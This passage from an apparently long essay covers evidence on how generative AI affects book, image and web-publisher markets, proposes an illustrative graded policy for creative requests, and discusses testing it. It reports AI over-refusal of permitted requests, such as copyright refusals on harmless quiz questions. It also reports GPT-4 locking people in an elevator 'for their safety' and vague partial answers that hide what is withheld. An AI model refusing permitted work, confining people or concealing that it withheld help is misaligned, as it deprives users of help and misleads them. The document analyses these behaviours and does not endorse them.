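Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated how much AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. The increase was 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. This gain was small given that releases tripled, and it came from moderately popular books. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before.

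The 7.2% comes from comparing the real market with the same market with the AI books removed. The calculation assumes that people would have written the same books either way, so it leaves out any book that an author gives up on because writing no longer pays.

Established authors don't seem to be giving up so far. In eight smaller categories with about 480,000 books, authors who had started before 2023 published more from 2024 onwards than their earlier output would suggest. But publishing more doesn't necessarily mean earning more. Suppose an author used to release one novel a year and earn $2,000 from it, and now releases two that earn $1,400 each. She earns $800 more a year for writing twice as many books. Reimers and Waldfogel would count her as more productive, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would count a 30% fall in revenue per book.

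The two studies conflict on one point. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books kept getting about as many ratings as before, which doesn't fit easily with the fall in revenue per novel. They covered cookbooks and travel guides as well as fiction, and they had to project how many ratings recent books would eventually receive. The sales figures are the better measure of what authors lose, though they cover only one part of the market.

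### Image marketplaces

The evidence that AI displaces human work is clearer for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace before and after generative AI arrived and concluded that AI products substituted for other products and crowded out their production. Buyers benefited because the variety and quality of the products on sale rose.

Reimers and Waldfogel mention two other studies of images. Kim, Jin and Lee found that established artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga-style art, produced less after text-to-image generators appeared. Peukert and colleagues found that stock photographers and illustrators cut their output when they learned that a company was using their work to train AI. The second result may have little to do with lost sales, since people who object to this use may stop supplying work even if customers still want it.

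Stock images are probably easier to replace than novels. Someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a presentation will take any decent one and seldom cares who made it. None of the three findings measures what happens to one artist, such as Greg Rutkowski, when thousands of people generate pictures in his style.

### AI answers and visits to websites

For summaries, the best evidence comes from web search. Google shows many users an AI Overview, a written answer above the usual links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the overviews and moved the links up to fill the space.

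When Google had an overview to show for a search, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The overviews cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a June revision that PPC Land describes. People who saw them didn't make up the difference by searching more often. Because people were assigned at random to see the overviews or not, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the figures on novels.

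Hiding the overviews didn't make people any less satisfied with their searches. Users might lose more if assistants declined to summarise books, because people without an overview still had a page of free links, while someone who can't get a summary may have to choose between buying a $30 book and going without.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. It compared search visits to English articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French, because Google had not yet made AI overviews standard in most of Europe. After the American launch in May 2024, English visits fell by about 5% relative to the other two languages. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches, so the effect on searches that showed one was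 probably larger.

Neither study isolates news sites. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* gives a figure for publishers, but a reported link is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Earlier research on news aggregators, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review, found the opposite effect. News sites in Spain lost visitors when Google News became unavailable there. An aggregator shows a headline and a link, so readers still must visit the site for the story, whereas an overview may already contain what they wanted to know.

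AI tools may also bring news sites some readers. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), publishers that blocked AI companies from collecting their pages lost about 7% of their total traffic within six weeks. Perhaps people who see a newspaper mentioned in an AI answer later visit it directly. But the publishers chose whether and when to block, so something else about them could explain part of the fall.

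### Previews and summaries of books

Giving away a book's text can raise its sales. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023), in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, studied what happened when Google scanned out-of-copyright books from a Harvard library and put the full text online for free. Google worked through the library shelf by shelf, so the order of scanning had little to do with how well each book was selling. Scanning raised sales of printed copies by 4.8% on average.

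The gain in sales came from little-known books, which people could now find by searching the text, and disappeared for popular books. Harvard's readers, who already had librarians and a good catalogue, borrowed the scanned books less. A Jotwell review of an earlier draft put the fall at about 36%. So the free text helped sell books to people who hadn't known about them, but replaced the printed copy for people who could easily find it anyway.

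A user who asks an assistant to summarise a named book already knows about it, so the summary is less likely to win the author a new reader than a search that turns up an unfamiliar title. Living authors would also miss part of the gain that Nagaraj and Reimers measured, because about half of it came from new editions of out-of-copyright books, which any publisher could print.

Excerpts seem to help sales too. EuroShop reports that Choi and colleagues found customers 31% more likely to buy an ebook when they could see both a preview and reviews, and 7% to 17% more likely when they could see only one. A preview lets readers judge a book while leaving most of it unread, and an assistant does something similar when it explains a historian's main argument and describes how she writes.

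Some companies sell short book summaries under licence. Jane Friedman reported that publishers and authors generally regard getAbstract's summaries as marketing, and that authors who had worked with the company didn't think the summaries had hurt their sales. These are the opinions of people who had agreed to take part. They suggest that a short summary can be harmless, but none of this evidence measures how a full chapter-by-chapter summary affects sales of a new book. The search experiment gives some reason to expect a loss, because people often stop looking once they have an answer.

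### What people ask fiction generators for

Researchers know more about people's requests for sequels than about whether the results replace purchases. Gupta and colleagues had no sales data, but few of the stories in the conversations they studied seem likely to have replaced a novel, because ChatGPT's replies averaged only 385 words. *Harry Potter* fan fiction averages around 20,000 words per piece, and the novels average 197,000. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, though, and newer models can write much longer stories.

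Many users wanted the same scene over and over. The most active one started nearly the same story, about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Among the most active 2% of users, 69% of story requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. Bookshops don't sell hundreds of versions of one scene, so it is hard to say what these users would otherwise have bought.

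Fiction generators could still take time that people would otherwise spend reading. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had just spent a week generating stories. The post begins "I enjoy neither writing nor reading", so novelists probably lost nothing in this case. They could lose more if keen readers developed the same habit.

Playing with a story may also keep people interested in the original. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit users who talk to existing characters on the chatbot service Character.AI, replay plots they have read or watched, and try out different storylines. One of them asked whether other people ever put a troubled character through therapy. These conversations might lead users back to the original or satisfy their interest in it, but nobody asked them what they bought afterwards.

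When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, *Game of Thrones* was still among the most common fictional worlds, so ordinary users do ask for stories about Martin's characters. Nobody can yet measure whether they will skip his sixth volume, because it is unpublished. The 2025 reader experiment, which tested imitations of authors' prose, didn't measure purchases either.

### Which creators are most exposed

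The evidence suggests that the creators at risk of losing sales are those whose customers want a type of product more than a particular person's work. They include stock-image artists, websites that answer factual questions, and self-published authors of romance and crime fiction. Kindle Unlimited may add to the risk for novelists, because subscribers can borrow another book at no extra cost. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written novels had a smaller lead over AI novels in genres with many titles in the programme.

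Writers of practical non-fiction may also lose sales. Reimers and Waldfogel found that peak monthly releases were nine times higher in 2025 than in 2022 for travel books, five times higher for self-help and three times higher for romance. Travel also had the highest share of books with AI text. They didn't measure whether writers of older guides lost income.

Famous novelists look safer mainly because nobody has tested whether such outputs reduce their sales. The sample of 14,419 novels contains almost no traditionally published books, so it can't show the effect on Margaret Atwood or Stephen King. Well-known authors also have less to gain from free summaries, since readers don't need help finding them.

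| Type of request | Best evidence | Likely effect on the original | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description or preview of a little-known book | Nagaraj and Reimers; Choi and colleagues | More sales | Moderate |
| Summary of every chapter of a new book | Indirect: Agarwal and Sen on search answers | Fewer sales | Low |
| Answer to a factual question | Agarwal and Sen; Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Fewer visits to websites | High for visits, low for income |
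| Sequel or missing ending | Gupta and colleagues on requests, with no sales data | Unknown | Low |
| Prose in a named author's style | The 2025 reader experiment, with no sales data | Unknown | Low |
| Genre novel for sale, with no author named | Chakrabarty and colleagues; Reimers and Waldfogel | Less revenue per book, more choice for readers | Moderate for the fall, low for AI as its cause |
| Generic commercial image | Goldberg and Lam | Fewer human-made images | Moderate |

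## How a graded policy could be written

Nobody yet knows how many sales an author loses to a sequel or pastiche of their work, so a developer can't base its rules on measured losses. It can instead set several levels of help according to what an assistant can detect in a request. The graded policy described here is an illustration. No company uses it, its thresholds are invented, and a developer with other priorities could change them.

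### Five features of a request

An assistant following this policy would look at five features:

1. what the output reuses, which may be an author's manner, the characters and plot, the content (facts and arguments) or the exact wording;
2. how much of the original's value the output delivers;
3. whether the creator is living and the work is on sale;
4. what the user says the output is for, such as private reading, teaching or sale;
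5. whether the user supplied the text.

Judging value is the hardest part, because it depends on why people buy the work. A good summary can supply nearly all the routes and opening hours in a guidebook, but naming the murderer in a detective novel doesn't replace the suspense of reading it. For an ordinary non-fiction book, the assistant under this policy assumes that a summary delivers most of the value if it goes through the chapters one by one or is longer than about 1,000 words.

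An assistant with web access can look up whether a work is still in copyright. Sharma and colleagues built a system in which one program flags requests that may involve protected works and a second searches the web for their copyright status. Only requests that pass both stages go to the model trained on fair use. Checking the title might also prevent some errors. In one of their examples, an older safeguard refused to quote the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel, citing the copyright on *A Brief History of Time*.

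### Four responses

OpenAI has already moved away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal with constructive alternatives. They were concerned with subjects such as virology, where a general explanation is harmless and a detailed one may not be. The amount of detail matters for book summaries too. With creative work there is a further option, because an assistant can write something complete that differs from what the user asked for. The illustrated policy therefore has four responses:

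- full help, in which the assistant does what the user asked;
- help in a changed form, in which the user gets a finished piece with something altered, such as new characters in place of Martin's;
- partial help with the limit stated openly, in which the assistant does some of the task and tells the user what it is leaving out;
- refusal with an alternative, in which the assistant declines the task and does something related.

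Whichever response it chooses, the assistant doesn't present its text as the named creator's own work.

Users may not like an openly stated limit. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate chatbot replies that ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. Among the replies that held something back, people preferred partial compliance, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the researchers defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that gives no sign of refusing anything, so people may have liked it partly because they didn't notice that something was withheld. The researchers also excluded copyright requests because they considered them usually unambiguously harmful, a description that doesn't seem to fit a request for a birthday poem.

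In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says that Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but shouldn't hand over a weaker version while implying that this is its best. The rule also has a practical reason in the case of book summaries, since a student who wrongly thinks she has the whole argument may skip the chapter that the exam is about.

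Refusals also vary in how much they help the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and found that 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, while 39% supplied an alternative. For requests involving creative work, supplying an alternative is better when the assistant can guess what would be useful, such as an analysis of a song whose lyrics it won't print. The models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals, which tends to blame the person asking. Most of the study's prompts concerned things like violence and fraud, but a fan who wants to know how a story ends has done nothing shameful, and the assistant can simply tell them what it will and won't write.

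A developer could teach a model to prefer the middle responses by adapting Yuan and colleagues' training method. They score each reply between 0 and 1 for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, and reward the model with the product, *h* × *s*. The developer could replace the safety score with a score for compliance with this policy. In an invented example, a full summary of a new book might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for compliance, giving 0.27. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. A short summary that openly states its limits might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training would favour it. The result depends on someone scoring compliance sensibly.

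### From features to a response

To choose a response, the assistant goes through these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Is the original out of copyright, or does the user own the rights? Give full help.
2. Would the output repeat a work's wording at length when the user hasn't supplied it, or does the user plan to sell a version of someone else's characters, plot or text? Refuse, with an alternative.
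3. Has the user supplied the text and asked for a summary, translation or edit for private use or teaching? Give full help.
4. Would the output deliver most of what people buy a current work for, or finish a story that a living author still plans to finish? Give partial help and state the limit.
5. Does the user plan to sell a long work in a named living author's manner? Help in a changed form.
6. If none of these applies, give full help.

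The assistant helps fully with criticism and parody, wherever they fall in the list, as long as the text really comments on the original and doesn't copy it at length.

### Six requests

A user wants a twelve-line birthday poem for his sister in the style of the poet and novelist Ben Lerner. The poem would reuse only Lerner's style, and nobody would have bought one of his collections instead. Nothing on the list gives the assistant a reason to decline, so it writes the poem.

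Another user asks for 400 words on each of the twelve chapters of a history book that came out last month. Nobody owns the facts in the book, but a 4,800-word summary would give many readers most of what they would have bought it for. Under the fourth question, the assistant tells the user that it won't summarize a new book chapter by chapter. It explains the historian's main argument and the kind of evidence she uses, and offers to answer particular questions. If the book had been out of print for decades, the assistant would write the full summary, because the author would have no sales of new copies to lose.

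The same user then uploads the ebook. The assistant now writes all 4,800 words, because the third question comes before the fourth. The user has probably paid for the book, and refusing would make the purchase less useful. Some people will upload pirated or borrowed copies, and under this policy they get the summary too.

A *Game of Thrones* fan asks for a scene-by-scene outline of how Martin's series ends. Martin still plans to write that ending, so the assistant gives partial help. It can list the plot lines he has left open and suggest a few ways each might go, as fans do on forums, but it tells the user that it won't plan the missing volumes. If the fan wanted one scene in which Tyrion and Jon Snow share a meal at an inn, the assistant would write it, because a single private scene wouldn't complete the series.

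Someone else wants a 90,000-word novel in Lerner's manner to sell on Amazon. The fifth question applies, so the assistant helps write a novel from the user's own premise, in a voice developed for that book rather than Lerner's. This is the hardest of the six responses to defend, because copyright doesn't protect his general style and nobody has shown that such novels reduce his sales. The argument for it is that an honest seller loses little if the book has its own voice, while Lerner doesn't have to compete with a product designed to sound like him.

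If the seller asks for the same thing in the style of Franz Kafka, who died in 1924, the assistant helps fully. It could even finish *The Castle*, which breaks off mid-sentence. Some of Kafka's English translators are still alive, so the assistant should avoid copying their sentences.

### Where the three views would set different levels

The table compares the illustrated policy with the response that each of the three views would favour.

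| Request | Illustrated policy | Lost sales | Harm to the creator | Lawful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday verse in a living poet's manner | Full help | Full help | Changed form, if consent is the main concern | Full help |
| Long chapter summary of a new book | Partial help | Partial help | Full help, with credit to the author | Changed form, in the assistant's own words and order |
| The same summary from the user's own copy | Full help | Full help | Full help | Full help |
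| Outline of an unfinished series' ending | Partial help | Full help | Refusal | Full help while the law is unsettled |
| Novel in a living author's manner, for sale | Changed form | Refusal, if aimed at the author's readers | Refusal | Full help |
| The same for an author dead a century | Full help | Full help | Full help | Full help |

Views differ most on the outline of Martin's ending, because he has no sales of that ending to lose but may still have a claim to be the one who writes it. People who want assistants to help with anything lawful would have to change their answer if Judge Stein or a later court ruled that such outlines infringe copyright.

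The summary of the new history book may reduce the historian's sales, but if it credits her, most objections about harm to the creator don't apply. Using the assistant's own words and order would reduce the legal risk but do little to protect her sales.

People agree less about Kafka than the table suggests, because anyone mainly worried about market dilution has no reason to treat a novel in Kafka's style differently from one in Lerner's.

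### How many new readers would make up for the lost ones?

Askell and colleagues recommend imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because an assistant's answers are "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should answer. For a book summary, it would be useful to estimate how many of the 1,000 would otherwise have bought the book.

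Suppose 1,000 people get a summary of a book. Without the summary, 50 of them would have bought the book, but half of those no longer do. The author loses 25 sales. The other 950 people wouldn't have bought the book, but the summary may interest some of them enough to buy it. The author breaks even if 25 of the 950 do, or about 2.6%.

More generally, let *b* be the share of people who would have bought the book and *s* the share of those buyers who stop because of the summary. To offset the lost sales, the share of the remaining people who must start buying is *bs* / (1 − *b*). With *b* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.5, that is 0.025 / 0.95, or 2.6% again. In the table, *s* stays at 0.5 and the number of likely buyers varies.

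| Likely buyers among 1,000 people | Sales lost | Share of the others who must buy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 100 | 12.5% |

An obscure book needs very few new readers to outnumber those it loses, while an eagerly awaited one needs a great many. This fits what Nagaraj and Reimers found for the books Google scanned.

A shorter summary could change the result. Suppose it satisfies only one in ten of the 50 likely buyers, so the author loses 5 sales instead of 25. If ten of the other 950 people then buy the book, she is five sales ahead. The long summary would have left her 15 behind even with those ten new buyers, and a refusal would have left her sales unchanged. These numbers show only that it's possible for partial help to be better for the author than refusal.

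An assistant can't observe any of these rates. It talks to the 1,000 people one at a time and almost never learns what they did next. Even if it found out that someone had bought the book, it wouldn't know whether they would have bought it anyway. Asking wouldn't help much, because people are poor judges of what they would have done, and anyone who wants the summary has a reason to give whatever answer will get it.

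So the assistant needs defaults based on guesses about the whole group. The illustrated policy rests on the guesses that a book on sale could lose buyers and that a long summary would satisfy more of them than a short one. Both guesses will be wrong about many individuals. OpenAI gives this lack of context as one reason for writing defaults down, since written defaults condense many separate judgments into guidance and make answers to similar prompts more alike.

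### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, points out that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, because someone has to work out what they mean each time. A popular assistant may get the same kind of request millions of times, so it seems worth putting a good deal of work into writing rules in advance.

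A rule will still give the wrong result for some requests. A 1,000-word limit blocks a 1,200-word summary of a 900-page biography, even though the summary replaces very little of the book, but allows a 900-word retelling of an 800-word picture book. An assistant told to judge how much value a summary delivers could handle both cases correctly, but it could also give two people different answers to the same request.

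That inconsistency can be hard to predict. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during an epidemic, the model locked them in for their own safety. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm. The model had interpreted the same laws in two different ways.

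He and colleagues then tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules until a panel of interpreters disagreed less about them, and they told the interpreters how to read a rule, much as courts have conventions for reading statutes. Both remedies made the judgments significantly more consistent. A developer could do the same with a phrase such as "most of what people buy a current work for" by adding examples for cookbooks, biographies and thrillers, and by telling the model to choose the more helpful response when two readings are equally reasonable. However, a panel could agree perfectly on a rule that is unfair to historians.

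Rules and standards also differ in who decides. Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that rules give power to the people who write them, while standards give it to whoever applies them. The company behind an assistant in a sense does both, but a standard leaves more to the model and less to the staff who draft policy. Mor, Abend and colleagues add that rules are easier to get around and that standards leave more room for bias. For example, a model judging "value" might protect authors who are widely discussed in its training data and overlook obscure ones.

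They prefer standards for Claude, partly because language models apply even detailed rules flexibly and approximately, so a precise rulebook can mislead the public about how precisely the model follows it. That is a good reason to test a model's behaviour rather than rely on its instructions, but a weaker reason to leave the instructions vague, because an author who objects to a summary needs to know what the assistant was supposed to do.

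Anthropic allows rules where mistakes are severe, where a model's judgment may not be sound enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The last condition applies to long passages of copied text and books sold under a false name, since people who want those have an incentive to keep arguing. The illustrated policy uses fixed rules for both. It leaves the fourth question, about value and unfinished stories, mostly to judgment. The word limit is a starting point, and the assistant can depart from it for a very long or very short book.

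### Claims that an assistant can't check

Many users will give a reason for their request, such as that they own the book, teach a class, or are the author. The assistant usually can't verify these reasons, but Askell and colleagues argue that an unverified reason can still make an innocent explanation more likely. It also shifts some of the responsibility for any harm onto a user who lies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns about user claims that unlock too much. In its example, a voter who wants to test her own beliefs asks the assistant to change her mind about a candidate, using details about her family. The assistant should decline to tailor its persuasion to her, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The same problem would arise if saying "I own a copy" were enough to get a full summary of a new book, since people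 would soon learn to say it whether or not they owned the book. The illustrated policy requires the user to supply the text itself, which takes more effort than typing a sentence.

The more harm a false claim could do, the less readily the assistant should believe it. If a man says he is a teacher and wants a page of imitation Lerner for his class, little harm is done if he is lying. If a user says she is Jane Friedman and wants a publishing guide with that name on the cover, a lie could produce another fraudulent book. For the second request, the assistant should look for stronger evidence, such as a publisher's system prompt confirming who uses the product, or a check the company has made on the account. Without that evidence, the assistant can still write the guide but leave Friedman's name off.

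A policy that reacts to what users say may also penalise those who are honest about their purpose. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. They concluded that training should focus on the answer's content. Likewise, "summarise every chapter" and "summarise every chapter so I don't have to buy it" would produce the same summary, so the illustrated policy treats them the same.

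The exception for users who say they plan to sell the output is awkward, because a seller who doesn't mention her plans can get a full novel in Lerner's manner, while one who mentions Amazon gets a changed version. This is tolerable only because the changed version disadvantages the honest seller so little. Refusing her outright would mostly lead sellers to hide their plans. Yuan and colleagues also make an exception for people who state a clear intention to do harm, and a user who says he will put Friedman's name on a book belongs in that group.

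### Long tasks in small pieces

A user who can't get twelve chapter summaries at once may ask for them one at a time, and each request will look modest. Askell and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of policies helps with tasks that people split up in this way. The assistant can keep track of what it has already summarized in the conversation and tell the user when the next instalment would add up to the summary it wouldn't write in one go.

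With fiction, the assistant should track how far the story has advanced, not how many words it has written or how long the user has been playing. The heaviest users in Gupta and colleagues' study of ChatGPT conversations asked for nearly the same scene again and again. A thousand versions of Tyrion and Jon Snow at the inn contain more words than a novel, but only connected scenes that resolve Martin's plot lines, even as few as thirty, bring his story closer to its end.

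Some honest users will hit the limit. A student in a reading group, for example, may ask about a different chapter each week with the book open beside her. She can get full help again by pasting in the passage she is asking about. A determined user may be able to avoid the limit by starting a new conversation, if the assistant has no record of the earlier ones. For the company, accepting this makes more sense than recording every chapter that each person asks about, which would be a lot of surveillance to protect a few book sales.

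When an assistant splits a task among copies of itself, the copy that plans the work has to apply the policy before assigning the parts. For example, if someone asks an AI agent to produce a complete *Winds of Winter*, one copy of the model may plan the book while others write a chapter each. A copy that receives only the instructions for chapter nine can't determine what the whole will be.

### Registers of creators' wishes

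The assistant would have to guess much less if it knew what the creator wanted. Companies or authors' societies could run a register for assistants to consult, listing either the creators who object (opt-out) or those who agree (opt-in).

Most creators will probably never sign an opt-out or opt-in register, so the default for unregistered creators matters more than the register itself. Suppose there are 100,000 published novelists and 4,000 of them register. An opt-out system would let assistants write sequels to the work of the other 96,000, while an opt-in system would not. Those 96,000 would include people who don't mind, people who would object but have never heard of the register, and dead authors whose heirs nobody can find.

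The default can vary by use. Opt-in suits products that trade on a person's name, such as the advice Grammarly offered from the perspective of named writers, and work for sale that uses a creator's characters. Opt-out seems fairer for private sequels and long summaries, where the harm is less certain and many authors don't object. No register should cover criticism, parody, short summaries or discussion of facts, because otherwise a historian could stop people from hearing about her findings.

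In the illustrated policy, an opt-in would raise the response to full help on the creator's terms, and an opt-out would lower it by one level. Martin has publicly refused permission to use the characters from his series, so the response to a request for an outline of his ending would drop from partial help to refusal with an alternative. A novelist who has abandoned a series and would enjoy seeing how others finish it could opt in, and her readers would get the whole outline.

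Style is harder to fit into a graded policy. If Lerner opted out of imitation by name, the user who wanted a birthday verse would still get one, perhaps with a similar sense of humour, but the assistant would not try to sound like him. A company may choose to honour the opt-out as a courtesy, though the law gives Lerner no such control.

Somebody also has to decide whose wishes count. A publisher may welcome long summaries as advertising while the author hates them, and a studio can license a character without consulting the person who drew it. One solution is to let the rights owner decide about adaptations and the author decide about the use of her name. The register would need a way to confirm identities without requiring a trademark, which Friedman didn't have when Amazon asked her for one. A publisher could vouch for its authors, and self-published writers could prove who they are with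 the accounts they use to sell their books.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets owners reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, but this covers copying by companies that analyse texts, not what an assistant later writes for a user. A separate entry for outputs would have to list sequels, imitation, summaries and names separately. It would also have to allow for creators changing their minds. An author who permits sequels while she is stuck on volume four may no longer want them once she has started volume five, and a reader who began a story under the old permission will want to know whether the assistant can still help finish it.

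## How a policy could be tested

A developer that adopts a graded policy still has to find out whether it works. There are three things to test:

1. whether the assistant follows the policy;
2. whether the policy is clear enough that different judges, given the same request, choose the same response;
3. whether the policy protects creators at an acceptable cost to users.

An assistant could follow a clear policy perfectly while authors lost as many sales as before, so evidence that a policy is clear and that assistants follow it doesn't show that it protects sales.

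### Pairs of prompts that differ in one feature

Suppose an assistant declines to summarise a new history book chapter by chapter. It may have responded to how much of the book the summary would deliver, or it may decline whenever a prompt contains a recent title. A tester can find out by writing a second prompt that changes one feature and should get a different response. These pairs would test the illustrated policy:

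| Feature that differs | Prompt that should get full help | Prompt that should get less |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text | "Summarise every chapter", with the ebook attached | The same request with only the title |
| Amount | The book's argument in 300 words | 400 words on each of its twelve chapters |
| Whether the author is living | A novel in Franz Kafka's manner, for sale | The same novel in Ben Lerner's manner |
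| Purpose | A novel in Lerner's manner, for private reading | The same novel, for sale |
| How far the story advances | One scene between Tyrion and Jon Snow | An outline of how Martin's series ends |

A useful score is the share of prompt pairs in which the assistant gets both prompts right. An assistant that ignores the feature that differs between the two prompts, for example by refusing everything, gets at most one right in each pair and so scores zero.

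Testers also need pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a request for a summary with and without the words "so I don't have to buy it".

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) used matching to test AI agents that choose pictures for websites, T-shirts and investor presentations. It paired 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service with 100 similar but restricted photographs from a commercial picture library. The agents could reliably tell the two kinds apart only by opening a file that contained the copyright notice. When the request didn't mention copyright, Claude 4.5 Opus chose a restricted picture about 38% of the time and Llama-4-Scout about 50%. An agent that ignored copyright would have chosen one about 50% of the time, because half the pictures were restricted.

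Telling the agents to respect copyright cut these rates to about 11% and 25%. Even telling them not to worry about licences cut the rate for every proprietary model, including Claude, whose rate fell to about 20%. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning copyright may have made these models more careful. Prompts that mention copyright could therefore make an assistant look better than it is, so most test prompts should leave it out, as most users do.

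*Copyright-Bench* tests how agents choose existing pictures, not what assistants write. It also can't measure over-refusal, because an agent could complete every task with a free picture.

### Two error rates

For a graded policy, over-refusal means giving less help than the policy allows, and under-refusal means giving more. If a user asks for a long summary of a new history book and the policy allows only a short one, refusing to discuss the book at all is over-refusal.

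If an assistant wrongly declines or weakens 12 of 200 test requests that should get full help, its over-refusal rate is 6%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so a tester should also report a range. The Wilson method, a standard choice, gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%. With 60 errors in 1,000 requests, the rate would still be 6%, but the interval would narrow to about 4.7% to 7.6%.

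The interval reflects only the random variation from sampling requests. It doesn't correct for a test made up of unusual requests. It is also too narrow if the 200 prompts are ten versions each of 20 requests, since an assistant that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

Combining the two error rates into one score can hide a large difference between assistants. Suppose one assistant makes 12 errors on 200 permitted requests and 30 on 200 restricted ones, while another makes 30 and 12. Both are right 89.5% of the time, but the first is better for users and the second for authors.

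The share of real requests that the policy permits also matters. Suppose it permits 98% of a million requests about creative work. At the first assistant's error rates of 6% for permitted requests and 15% for the rest, 58,800 people would get less help than they should and 3,000 would get more. A developer that looked only at the percentages might focus on the error that affects fewer people.

### What existing tests measure

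Scharrenberg and Sun found that the usual copyright benchmarks for language models, including a 2024 comparison of methods for removing copyrighted text from models, rely on exact or near-exact text matches. CopyBench, another 2024 benchmark, was a partial exception because it also measured non-literal copying. A test based on matching words would miss most machine-written sequels.

Such tests can also reward models simply for refusing. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) tested how models that can read images respond to requests to repeat, extract, paraphrase and translate copyrighted material. Models that refused more often copied less, with a correlation of about −0.8 for extraction, as expected, since a refusal contains no copied text. But under a policy that lets users translate pages they have supplied, some of those refusals would be errors.

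Researchers sometimes find over-refusal while studying something else. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions to see how well they judged their own confidence. Some questions required looking up a word in a text, and most of the refusals on these were about copyright. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models accounted for most of these refusals, while Anthropic's models hardly ever refused. Choosing one of four answers would probably have reproduced very little of any book.

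A tester also has to use the product the public uses. Anthropic's ban on lyrics is in the system prompt for its consumer apps, so testing through the developer API would miss it.

OpenAI's own test covers its Model Spec much more broadly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can't give a useful error rate for the rule on creators alone. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the overall scores don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters.

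### A model trained on fair use

The fair-use model built by Sharma and colleagues is the closest existing work to a test of a graded policy. They worked with ten intellectual property lawyers to choose nine types of risky request, including alternative endings, fan fiction, detailed summaries and style imitation that borrows protected content. They trained a model on US fair use rulings, then on 9,000 prompts of these nine types. Each prompt came with two answers, and the lawyers picked the one that was more lawful and more helpful.

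The score for an answer combines helpfulness, *H*, with safety, *S*, which is 1 minus the estimated risk of infringement. If both count equally, the score is 2*HS* / (*H* + *S*). A full summary with *H* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.3 scores 0.45. A bare refusal with *H* at 0.1 and *S* at 1 scores 0.18, and a short summary with *H* at 0.6 and *S* at 1 scores 0.75. An answer has to do reasonably well on both measures to score high.

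Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared their fair-use training with SHIELD, an earlier safeguard that mostly refuses. Which system did better depended on the measure. SHIELD copied less, scoring 2.06 for overlap with protected text against the fair-use model's 3.28 (lower is better). The fair-use model did better on the combined score, by 0.76 to 0.21, and on fan fiction, by 0.88 to 0.10. Copyright experts who didn't know which system had written each answer gave the fair-use model about 8 out of 10.

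These results are good evidence that a model can learn to offer something useful instead of refusing, but weaker evidence that it can tell when to help in full, because every test prompt came from the same nine risky categories as its training. None was a plainly harmless request, such as a birthday poem in Ben Lerner's style, so the model might over-refuse those without losing points. The scores also depend on a fairly strict reading of the law, under which even non-commercial fan fiction is a derivative work. Someone who wants assistants to help with all doubtful cases would count some of the "safe" answers as over-refusals.

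### Using a model as the judge

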